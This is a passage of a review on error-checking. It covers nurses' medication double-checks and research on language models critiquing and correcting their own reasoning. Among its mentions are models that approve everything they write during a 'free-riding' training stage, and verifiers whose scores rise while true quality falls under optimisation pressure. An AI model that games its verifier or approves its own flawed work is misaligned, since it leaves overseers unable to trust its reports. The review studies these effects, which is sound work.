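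The benefit also depended on experience. Among nurses with at least five years of clinical experience, detection rose from 63.2% with single checks to 82.5% with independent double-checks. Among less experienced nurses, it went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The less experienced nurses did better than their seniors when checking alone, but appeared to reduce their effort more when they had a partner.

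Evidence for double-checking is also mixed outside hospitals. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, and none found that two people detected errors better than one. But in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people looked for misrouted trains in pairs, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Westbrook co-wrote both papers and the 2019 review of medication checks, so much of this evidence comes from one research group.

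Westbrook now argues that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. An American paediatric intensive care unit dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk drugs and saw no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. That is reassuring, but a single unit might have too few catastrophic errors to reveal a small increase.

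ISMP would keep independent checks at the few points where a mistake could do the most harm, and would first use stronger barriers such as barcode scanning and computer alerts that block an order. ISMP and Westbrook agree that hospitals should not double-check everything, but differ on whether a rule or the nurse should choose which doses to double-check. A five-year English research programme that began in January 2025 should provide better evidence (Halligan, 2025). It will develop a safe way for one nurse to check medicines alone, then test in a trial whether hospitals can double-check less without harming more patients.

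## Whether a language model can find its own mistakes when asked

A language model that reviews its own answer is even more primed to accept it than a nurse who checks a volume after hearing what it should be, because the model rereads its whole solution before judging any part of it.

In the usual procedure, the model first answers a question. A program then sends back the question and the answer with an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and determine whether it's correct", and the model writes a critique. The model then answers the question again with the critique included in the prompt. The program can repeat the critique and revision for several rounds. The model gets no new facts between rounds, so any improvement has to come from better use of the information it already has.

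### Gains that depended on an answer key

Early reports of such loops were encouraging, but two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only if its answer was wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the loop with and without this help. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The table gives the percentage of right answers.

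| Test | Model | First answer | After revision, with the answer key | After two rounds, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-4 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

With the answer key, the model was never asked to revise a right answer, so the false-alarm rate was zero by design. The key also let the model rule out choices it learned were wrong. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so after one wrong choice is ruled out, two different random guesses among the remaining four would include the right answer half the time. Such guessing alone would have taken GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

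Without the answer key, every score fell. Some of the drops were small, and GPT-4 answered only 200 questions each on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA and 100 on HotpotQA, so its loss on CommonSenseQA was four answers. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 also did worse after revision under each of three wordings of the review instruction. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

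They found another source of apparent gains in a test where the model had to write a text using a given list of concepts. The instructions for revision described the task more fully than the instructions for the first attempt. When the researchers put the fuller description in the first instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, supports the diagnosis of poor judgement. When five models that did not reason at length before answering tried to correct themselves, they changed 342 right answers to wrong ones and fixed 233 wrong answers. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct.

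### Finding the wrong step

Tyen and colleagues tested separately whether models could find mistakes and whether they could fix them. They showed five models chains of reasoning written by PaLM 2 and asked for the number of the first wrong step, or "No" if there was none. GPT-4 did best, but even when it judged each step separately, it gave the right response for only 52.9% of the chains. As the researchers moved from one question about the whole chain to a written analysis of every step, the models reported more mistakes in chains that had none, because each additional judgement was another chance for a false alarm.

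To test repair, the researchers had PaLM 2 redo its work from the first mistake, as on the shuffled-objects puzzle. A program deleted the wrong step and everything after it, and the model wrote a different step and continued from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers across the five tasks, compared with between 5% and 22% when the model restarted from a randomly chosen step. Knowing the mistake's location clearly helped, but the model never had to read the mistake or say what was wrong with it.

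Tyen and colleagues also simulated error-finders of different accuracy. On most tasks, once the finder was correct about 60–70% of the time, restarting fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than the share of right answers it spoiled. GPT-4 was less accurate than that, and a model that usually answers correctly would need an even more accurate finder. The researchers also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 on four of the tasks at a time and tested it on the fifth. It located mistakes better than the large version on four of the five tasks, but never in more than 38% of reasoning chains.

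More recent models still have difficulty locating errors, particularly in long records. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on records of agents' runs. Their accuracy at naming the exact step where a run went wrong fell from 63.2% on short scientific tasks to at most 26.8% on long software tasks. It was easier to tell whether a run contained any error. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. One probable reason is that an early mistake makes many later steps wrong too, and a checker may notice those later steps first.

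Dividing the reasoning into separate steps helps models locate their mistakes a little better. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), larger models placed their error too late in 25% of cases when their reasoning had discrete steps and in 30% when it did not. When a model places the error too late, its revision starts from text that still contains the mistake.

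In most of these tests, the model checked reasoning it had not written. GPT-4 missed nearly half of the mistake locations in PaLM 2's reasoning, so a bias toward their own output cannot be the only reason models have difficulty finding mistakes.

### Do stronger models make harder errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, from January 2026, tested how well three models detect and repair their own errors, measuring the two separately. All three were given the same 500 school mathematics problems, chosen for their complexity. DeepSeek-Chat got 30 wrong, Claude 3 Haiku got 148 and GPT-3.5 got 168. Each model then reviewed its own wrong solutions.

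GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its errors but repaired only 26.8%. DeepSeek recognised 56.7% and repaired 16.7%. Claude recognised only 10.1% but repaired the most, 29.1%. Claude could repair more errors than it recognised because the two tests used different instructions, and a model that solves a problem again may reach the right answer without identifying its original mistake.

The paper's explanation for DeepSeek's low rate is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A model can easily fix an arithmetic slip on a second look, but if it misread the problem, it will probably misread it again. Misreadings and faulty logic made up 77% of DeepSeek's errors and 38% of GPT-3.5's.

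The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek repaired five of 30 errors, and the uncertainty range of 6% to 35% includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, which depends on the ability in question. Claude does not fit the pattern, because it repaired the largest share of its errors even though 63% of them were misreadings or faulty logic.

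The detection figures also need care because the researchers asked for verdicts only on wrong solutions. A model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%, so GPT-3.5's 81.5% may partly reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong. The repair results have the same limitation. With up to three rounds of review, GPT-3.5 repaired 67.9% of its errors and Claude 60.8%, but the correct solutions, which review might have spoiled, had already been removed using the answer key.

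*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* gave each model its own hint about where the error was. With the hint, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. (The paper says that hints hurt all three models, but its figures show DeepSeek repairing eight errors with a hint and five without.) These declines seem to contradict Tyen and colleagues' results, but PaLM 2 had received the true locations, while these hints came from the models themselves. A wrong hint may focus the model's attention on a correct step.

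*MMErroR* (2026) supports this reading. On 200 questions that combined images and text, showing models a faulty chain of reasoning hardly improved their answers. Marking the wrong step helped modestly, and naming the type of error helped more, especially for the strongest models. This suggests that even strong models can correct errors when given a good diagnosis.

### Problems whose answers are easy to check

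Self-correction should work best where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, from June 2026, tested this with five models and several types of task. The clearest case was satisfiability, or SAT, in which the model has to set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. Take three conditions:

- A or B
- not A, or C
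- not B, or not C

Setting all three variables to true meets the first two conditions but breaks the third. Reading down the list shows which condition failed, and switching B to false fixes it without breaking the others. With 50 variables there are more than a thousand trillion possible settings, but checking one of them still takes a single pass through the conditions.

On these problems, a second pass raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%, and a Gemini Pro model's from 97% to 100%. On average, the second pass eliminated about two-thirds of a model's errors, and it changed at most 2.1% of any model's answers from right to wrong.

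The pattern was very different on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on the multiple-choice questions rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after it reviewed its answers, but it abandoned more than three-quarters of the answers it had got right. That looks more like guessing again than checking. In the word game Codenames, where the model gives a one-word clue to a set of target words, the same model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, which lowered its score.

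The researchers also had two other models rate how easy it is to verify an answer to each subtask of a difficult reasoning test. Subtasks rated easier to verify tended to show larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The exact strength of the relationship is uncertain because language models supplied the ratings and SAT is the only test with an almost perfect check.

Zhang's September 2026 test was broader, with 29 openly available models, and its results were less favourable. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 comparisons on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, where the model judges whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

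Asking a model to revise its answers can lower its accuracy when most of them are already right. On BoolQ, 89% of Llama-3.1-70B's first answers were right. When it revised them, it corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still gained only 122 right answers and lost 159. Average BoolQ accuracy across 11 models fell with all five wordings of the instruction to reconsider. It fell least when the wording was neutral, and models gave up more right answers the more forcefully the wording pushed them.

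Some of the gains may have little to do with reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, which improved by 25.5 points on GSM8K, started from 17.4%, far below the scores usually reported for it on that test. Zhang warns that output limits and the way a program extracts the final answer can change the measured result, so a second pass that only finishes or reformats an answer could be counted as a successful correction.

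A developer could have the model revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained classifiers to pick out those answers using signs available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ started at 80.8%, fell to 72.3% when it revised every answer, and rose to 86.0% with selective revision. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier allowed none of the useful changes, so selective revision lost the whole gain. These results are provisional because Zhang could not confirm in every case that the tuning and test questions were separate.

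### The same error in someone else's words

A model sometimes fails to correct an error in its own output that it would correct in someone else's text. This failure is called the self-correction blind spot. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured it by planting identical errors in the user's message and in the model's own reply. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. The model corrected the answer to 2 when it appeared in the user's message, but when it was the beginning of the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

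Nobody asked for a review. With the error in its own reply, the model could only continue writing, so the experiment tests whether correction begins unprompted. Tsui defines the size of the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

When a GSM8K solution contained a planted error, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time if the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time if it was in the model's own reply. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was 97%. It averaged 64.5% over 14 models and three sets of errors, which ranged from trivial sums to real mistakes in hard mathematics. All 14 models answered without reasoning at length first, including four Qwen3 models that had their reasoning mode switched off. Models that did reason at length first had little or no blind spot.

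Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed to correct the error. Tsui traces the problem to the examples developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant, which are mostly polished answers. In several widely used collections, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical example written by a reasoning model contains dozens.

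To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%, and accuracy on GSM8K problems with errors planted as the model's own rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were mathematical, which suggests that the model learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics.

Neither remedy has been shown to preserve correct answers, which matters most for a model that is usually right. Every item in the benchmark contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would cause a model to abandon a correct answer.

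Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each mistake to the model that had made it as if a user had written it. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, so the blind spot for their own errors explains only that share. The models probably lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

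### Changing the label on a claim

Apparent authorship also affects a model's judgement when someone asks it for a review. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a single false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning. They kept the problems on which the model carried on without correcting the claim, then told it to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result.

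In the comparison conditions, the model also saw an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user message, a calculator output or an entry in the system's memory. The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in most of them. In ten combinations, at least one label significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected it 86.7% of the time when the claim also appeared as a memory entry.

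Copying the claim draws attention to it, which might explain the effect without any role for authorship. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-72B. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors raised the rate from 16.7% with the plain audit to 23.3% with the best of three warnings, compared with 70.0% for the memory label. But putting the copy in brackets, with no author indicated, doubled the rate to 33.3%, so part of the benefit comes from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text.

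The relabelling made models point out the false claim, but did not significantly change how often their final answers were right. Many models had recalculated without saying so and reached the correct result anyway, as PaLM 2 did when it restored its missing word. An explicit objection is still useful to a person reading the log, but relabelling does not solve the problem of finding the error, because the researchers had planted the claim and knew which sentence to copy.

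Labels can also affect whether a model adopts an error. A separate test used problems that Qwen2.5-72B had first solved correctly. Its final answer repeated a planted claim about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. Just one instruction to treat the memory containing the claim as true and not verify it raised that rate to 70%.

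### Why another critique may add no evidence

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that approval from five critiques makes an answer trustworthy when a single critique is unreliable. Let C stand for whether the answer is correct, E₁ to Eₖ for the verdicts of k critiques, and Z for a state that all the critiques share, such as a false belief or a type of problem that the model habitually gets wrong. The mutual information I(C; Z) measures how much knowing Z would reduce uncertainty about C. All the quantities below are conditional on the model's answer.

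The argument assumes that the verdicts depend on correctness only through Z. In other words, someone who already knew Z would learn nothing more about C from the verdicts, so I(C; E₁…Eₖ | Z) = 0. The information that Z and the verdicts together carry about C can be split in two ways:

I(C; Z) + I(C; E₁…Eₖ | Z) = I(C; E₁…Eₖ) + I(C; Z | E₁…Eₖ)

The second term on the left is zero by assumption, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore

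I(C; E₁…Eₖ) ≤ I(C; Z)

However many critiques the model writes, together they cannot reveal more about correctness than the shared state does.

Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and that a critique approves 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. One approval raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to 88%. Five approvals would raise it to 99% if the critiques were independent. But if the same belief determines all five verdicts, the last four add no information and the probability stays at 88%, so anyone who counts them as separate evidence will be much too confident. Brilliant derives this overconfidence from the assumption of a shared belief and does not measure it in real models.

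The assumption is closest to true for the natural errors in Tsui's tests. If a model fails to correct about nine in ten of its own mistakes even when they seem to come from a user, the cause is probably what the model has learned, and every further critique will rely on the same learning. A misreading of the problem may persist through repeated critiques in the same way, which would explain why DeepSeek benefited little after the first round in the January 2026 experiment.

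The case is less clear for planted errors. Brilliant suggests that "Wait" changes the context enough to break the dependence on the shared state. A program can add the word to every answer, so it carries no information about whether an answer is correct. It can help only by getting the model to use knowledge it already had. Whether that violates the assumption depends on how much Z includes. The assumption is easier to accept if Z covers everything the model knows, but the bound is then loose because Z may reveal a great deal about correctness. If Z covers only the model's blind spots, the bound is tight, but the assumption will often be false.

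The narrow version of the assumption fails for SAT problems. A model that checks the conditions one by one performs a new calculation, and the result depends directly on whether the answer is correct. A second pass can therefore catch a slip made in the first without any outside information. Brilliant allows for such exceptions and also expects a fresh instance of the same model, which has not seen the original reasoning, to share fewer of its errors. When the answer depends on a fact the model has misremembered, the model has no comparable calculation to run, and a further critique relies on the same faulty memory.

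## Self-checking learned in training or built into the reasoning format

The poor results of 2023 came from models that were told to review answers they had already given. Developers have since trained models to question their own steps as they reason, and these models show little or no blind spot for their own errors. The case for letting a model check itself now rests mainly on this training and on reasoning formats that make errors easier to find.

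### Why rewarding right answers encourages backtracking

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of training in which the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program compares each final answer with the known one. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one earns nothing. Training then makes the model more likely to write the text of the rewarded solutions.

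A model can learn to correct itself when training rewards only correct answers, even if nobody labels its errors or shows it how to recover. Suppose it attempts a problem eight times and makes the same error each time. In six attempts it continues to a wrong answer, and in the other two it writes "wait", goes back and gets the right one. Only those two attempts earn a reward, so the model becomes slightly more likely to go back next time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way, learned to spend longer on problems by re-evaluating its first approach.

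The reward is crude. A solution in which two errors cancel gets the same reward as a sound one, as does a pointless "wait" in a solution that was already right compared with a useful one. In 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues trained correction more directly with a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe.

### Checks along the way and checks at the end

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep thinking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models and compared each possible answer stated in a solution with the one before it. Over 90% of the time, the thinking in between only confirmed the earlier answer. For most models, it turned a wrong answer into a right one in less than 2% of cases.

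A good checker confirms right answers, so a high rate of confirmation is not a fault in itself. The extra thinking also raised every model's accuracy, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, whereas the reviews that Huang and colleagues requested had lowered accuracy. But the extra thinking made up 17% to 48% of the text, and the models did more of it on easy problems than on hard ones.

Much of the useful checking happens before the model reaches an answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided 1,260 solutions into short steps and mapped how each step used earlier ones. On average, a reasoning trace contained 19.1 checks of a recent step and 6.1 of a finished answer. In one check of a recent step, a model had given a chemical group a mass of 16 + 13 = 31. It wrote "wait", changed the sum to 16 + 29 = 45 and went on to its answer.

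When a local check led to an explicit correction, 64% of the original steps and 84% of their replacements were right. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a right final answer (20%, compared with 5% of the original steps). Most of the replaced steps were already right, so local checks raise false alarms too. These figures are approximate because language models did most of the mapping and judged the steps. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often final checks merely restate the answer. They cite earlier studies for that, and the results of Kang and colleagues agree.

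Checking a step immediately is easier because the model hardly has to search for the suspect step, which is the one it just wrote. Many of the errors the check misses are harmless. About 80% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. An overseer who rejected every solution containing a wrong step would therefore reject many right answers.

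Kang and colleagues also tested the effect of training models on solutions that continue after the first answer. They cut solutions off after the first to the sixth appearance of an answer, and trained two small models on sets with the same total amount of text. Training on the longest versions gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Some of the improvement in first answers could still come from self-checking, since the method did not count checks made before the first answer.

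### Training a model to mark its own proofs

A program can check a numerical answer against an answer key, but it cannot mark a proof written in ordinary language unless someone first translates it for a proof assistant. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to mark such proofs. They had noticed that a model asked to both write and assess a proof tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

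They trained the verifier first. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier had to list each proof's problems and predict the mathematicians' score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores.

This still let the verifier give a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. The mathematicians also scored some of the verifier's critiques, and the team used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the problems in a critique are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward then also depended on the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the ratings came from the meta-verifier, they are not an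 independent measure of the improvement.

The team then trained a generator to write a proof followed by a critique of it. For a response in the right format, the reward was

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and m is the rating of its critique. If the critique gets full marks (m = 1), the rewards are as follows.

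| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting failure than for falsely claiming success. It gets the highest reward if it finds and fixes the flaws before it finishes.

As the generator improved, a single reading by the verifier caught fewer of its errors. The team had the verifier read each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any problems it reported. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques supported, or 1 if no critique found a real problem. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. These scores helped train the next verifier, and in the last two rounds of training they replaced human labels entirely. The final generator could also verify proofs.

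For the hardest problems, the same model wrote 64 proofs and criticised each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

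This is the best evidence that a model can check its own reasoning on difficult problems. It does not show how much the training in self-criticism contributed, because the search also relied on a great many attempts. Shao and colleagues found that proofs improved over successive revisions, but they measured the improvement with their own verifier, which had also supplied the generator's rewards.

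### Very strict checks at the 2026 Olympiad

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to this system that left out the reward for self-criticism. The system used three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, one of them trained with a reward design that otherwise largely followed DeepSeek's. All three versions wrote proofs, and two also checked them. Without outside tools, the system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold. A reward for self-criticism might have raised the score further.

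It accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave full marks. In a test on 300 mostly difficult proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the proofs that a jury of three other companies' models considered wrong, and rejected 81.3% of those the jury considered right. These false alarms mostly slow the system down, because it keeps rejected proofs, revises copies of them and can still submit an original. They would greatly reduce accuracy if the model replaced every answer it flagged. In the formula for accuracy after a check, the false-alarm rate f is very high, but the share b of falsely flagged answers that the system spoils is small.

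Strict checking did not remove errors that all the checkers shared. In the test, all three versions of the model gave one accepted proof full marks in every check, although it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. At the Olympiad, the system's own checkers and the outside jury both overrated its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, to which the official markers gave one point each.

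*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also used a meta-verifier to train a proof checker, and accepted a proof only if it passed eight separate checks. The checker outperformed GPT-5.5 on proofs set aside for testing.

Learning to check can also improve a model's solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to verify their own solutions. One model then averaged 21.7% on six mathematics tests, compared with 20.2% after training to solve problems, and its reasoning was nearly a quarter shorter. Early gains in self-verification can be misleading, because if a model approves everything it writes, its verification accuracy rises as its answers improve. *FABSVer* (2026), which trained models to solve and verify together, found an early "free-riding" stage of this kind before the models learned to verify.

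### Returning to the last good step

Changing how a model lays out its reasoning can help without any further training. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* introduces a method called Thought-ICS, which works like this:

1. The model writes one thought at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction, until it reaches an answer.
2. Either the model or an oracle, a program with the answer key, judges the answer. If the verdict is "right", the process stops.
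3. The model rereads its numbered thoughts and names the first wrong one.
4. A program deletes that thought and everything after it. The model continues from the last good thought, and its new answer goes back to stage 2.

In one run with an oracle, Qwen-32B was asked to find the distance between two parallel lines. It used a faulty method in its third thought and got a wrong answer. It first attributed the error to the fourth thought, so its next attempt kept the faulty method and failed again. It then attributed the error to the third thought, switched methods and got the correct distance, 7.

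With an oracle to flag wrong answers, the method raised the accuracy of eight models by between 15 and 31 percentage points. Much of this gain came from the answer key, as in the 2023 experiments. To isolate the effect of the format, the researchers ran the same procedure on the same solutions written as continuous text, and the model had to quote the passage where it went wrong. Dividing the solutions into separate thoughts led to 34% more corrections than continuous text. Part of that advantage arose because about 27% of the attempts to locate an error in continuous text produced nothing the program could use.

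Restarts succeeded 2.7 times as often when three Claude models judged the remaining thoughts to be free of errors. This fits Tyen and colleagues' finding that knowing where a mistake is helps in fixing it. But the ratio probably overstates the benefit of finding the right step, because errors in easier problems may be easier both to find and to fix.

### When the model has to decide alone

Without the oracle, most of the gain disappeared. Accuracy changed by −0.4 to +3.9 points for six Llama and Qwen models, but rose by 15.9 and 22.2 points for OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models.

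Those two results are weaker support for self-checking by reasoning models than they appear, because the researchers left the space for private thinking empty when the models wrote their first solutions. Those solutions ran to a little over 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while the checks used more than 10,000 tokens per problem. Much of the gain may therefore come from letting the models think at length. Rewriting the whole solution after a critique helped them almost as much as returning to a particular step.

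The models' weak point was judging whether an answer was wrong. When they reviewed a first solution while able to see it, they flagged 55% of wrong answers and accepted 89% of right ones. The researchers also tried a more independent check, in which the model wrote questions about the facts and calculations in its solution, answered each one without seeing the solution, and then gave a verdict. This raised detection to 59% with no increase in false alarms, a small gain for the extra work.

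Over repeated rounds, the models flagged a growing share of wrong answers but accepted a shrinking share of right ones. This is probably partly a selection effect, because accepted answers leave the loop and later rounds have a higher share of problems where the model tends to reject its own answers.

Across all rounds, the ordinary review corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At these rates, a model would lose accuracy by checking itself if more than about 73% of its first answers were right, since the break-even accuracy is 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.039). The rates are averages over very different models, so the break-even point for any one of them could be well above or below 73%.

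### Signs of doubt inside the model

A model may have more information about its errors than its verdicts show. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) put 7,227 factual questions to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They then showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct and let it answer again. Gemma judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

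That gain weakens the argument that a critique cannot correct a misremembered fact because it relies on the same faulty memory. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to people, who may fail to recall a fact but still recognise that a suggested answer is wrong.

The researchers recorded Gemma's internal activity at the line break after its answer, before it had read the instruction to check that answer. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from this activity which errors Gemma would notice. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the analysis. The best combination of outward signs, such as Gemma's stated confidence, scored 0.715.

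Predicting which errors Gemma could correct was much harder. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the classifier's score was only 0.614. Outward signs did no better than chance, so the classifier adds some information, but it would be a poor guide to which revisions to trust.

The internal signal seems to influence the verdict. When the researchers removed the information about the answer from the network's input, Gemma could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the activity at the line break alone recovered about three-quarters of this ability. Removing only that activity had no effect, probably because the end of the answer carries the same information.

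The main findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on such signals when they backtrack. The researchers did not test this, and most of their experiments used factual questions with no written reasoning. If they are right, training on checkable answers teaches a model to use signals it already has. That would fit Tsui's finding that the single word "Wait" often prompts a correction.

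### What the training depends on

These models learned to check themselves from outside feedback. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from answer keys, and DeepSeekMath-V2 from proofs and critiques that mathematicians had scored. This is still self-correction as defined here, because the trained model receives no new information about its answer while it works. But the reliance on outside feedback affects how widely the skill applies, since training can reward a good check only if there is some other way to tell right from wrong.

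*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a verifier must be accurate, take far less computation than producing an answer, and be hard to fool even for a model trained to score well on it. According to the paper, only formal systems, such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games, now meet all three requirements. If a verifier's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, picking the best-scoring of N answers yields only ρ times the improvement that a perfect verifier would give. In a simulation with ρ = 0.5 and 4,096 answers, the improvement was 50.2% of the maximum. Training against a fixed, learned verifier can be worse, because the verifier's scores may keep rising after true quality has started to fall.

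DeepSeekMath-V2 is a partial counterexample, because mathematicians confirmed that many of its proofs were right even though its verifier was a learned model. Retraining the verifier on the generator's latest proofs may have made it less likely to accept flawed ones. The method also suits mathematics because, unlike a business strategy or a political forecast, a proof sets out its whole argument and experts usually agree on whether it works.

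Some self-checking carries over to other subjects. Lee and colleagues found local checks in arguments about debatable policies as well as in mathematics and science. When the models expressed doubt, it tended to be about arguments that people had rated as weaker. Tsui retrained a model on examples of correction, almost all of them non-mathematical, and this made it better at correcting mathematics.

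The results were less encouraging in *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025), which tested eight models on an open-ended task. Each model had to write four new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test that were clear and did not copy existing ones. Questions on this test have an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

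Only 59 of the 256 first attempts met the rules. The models were then told which questions had failed, explained why and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but in 80.8% of the failures the researchers classified, the model repeated the same kind of fault. Models trained to reason at length improved no more than the others. An outside judge had already detected the failures, so the difficulty was in using an explanation of the fault to fix it.

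The test has weaknesses. Three language models judged the questions, any one of them could mark a question as failed, and their combined verdicts agreed only moderately with people's. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. For now, signs of reconsidering in a model's chain of thought are weaker evidence that it has caught its errors in open-ended work than in mathematics.

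## Checking by tools, tests and proof assistants

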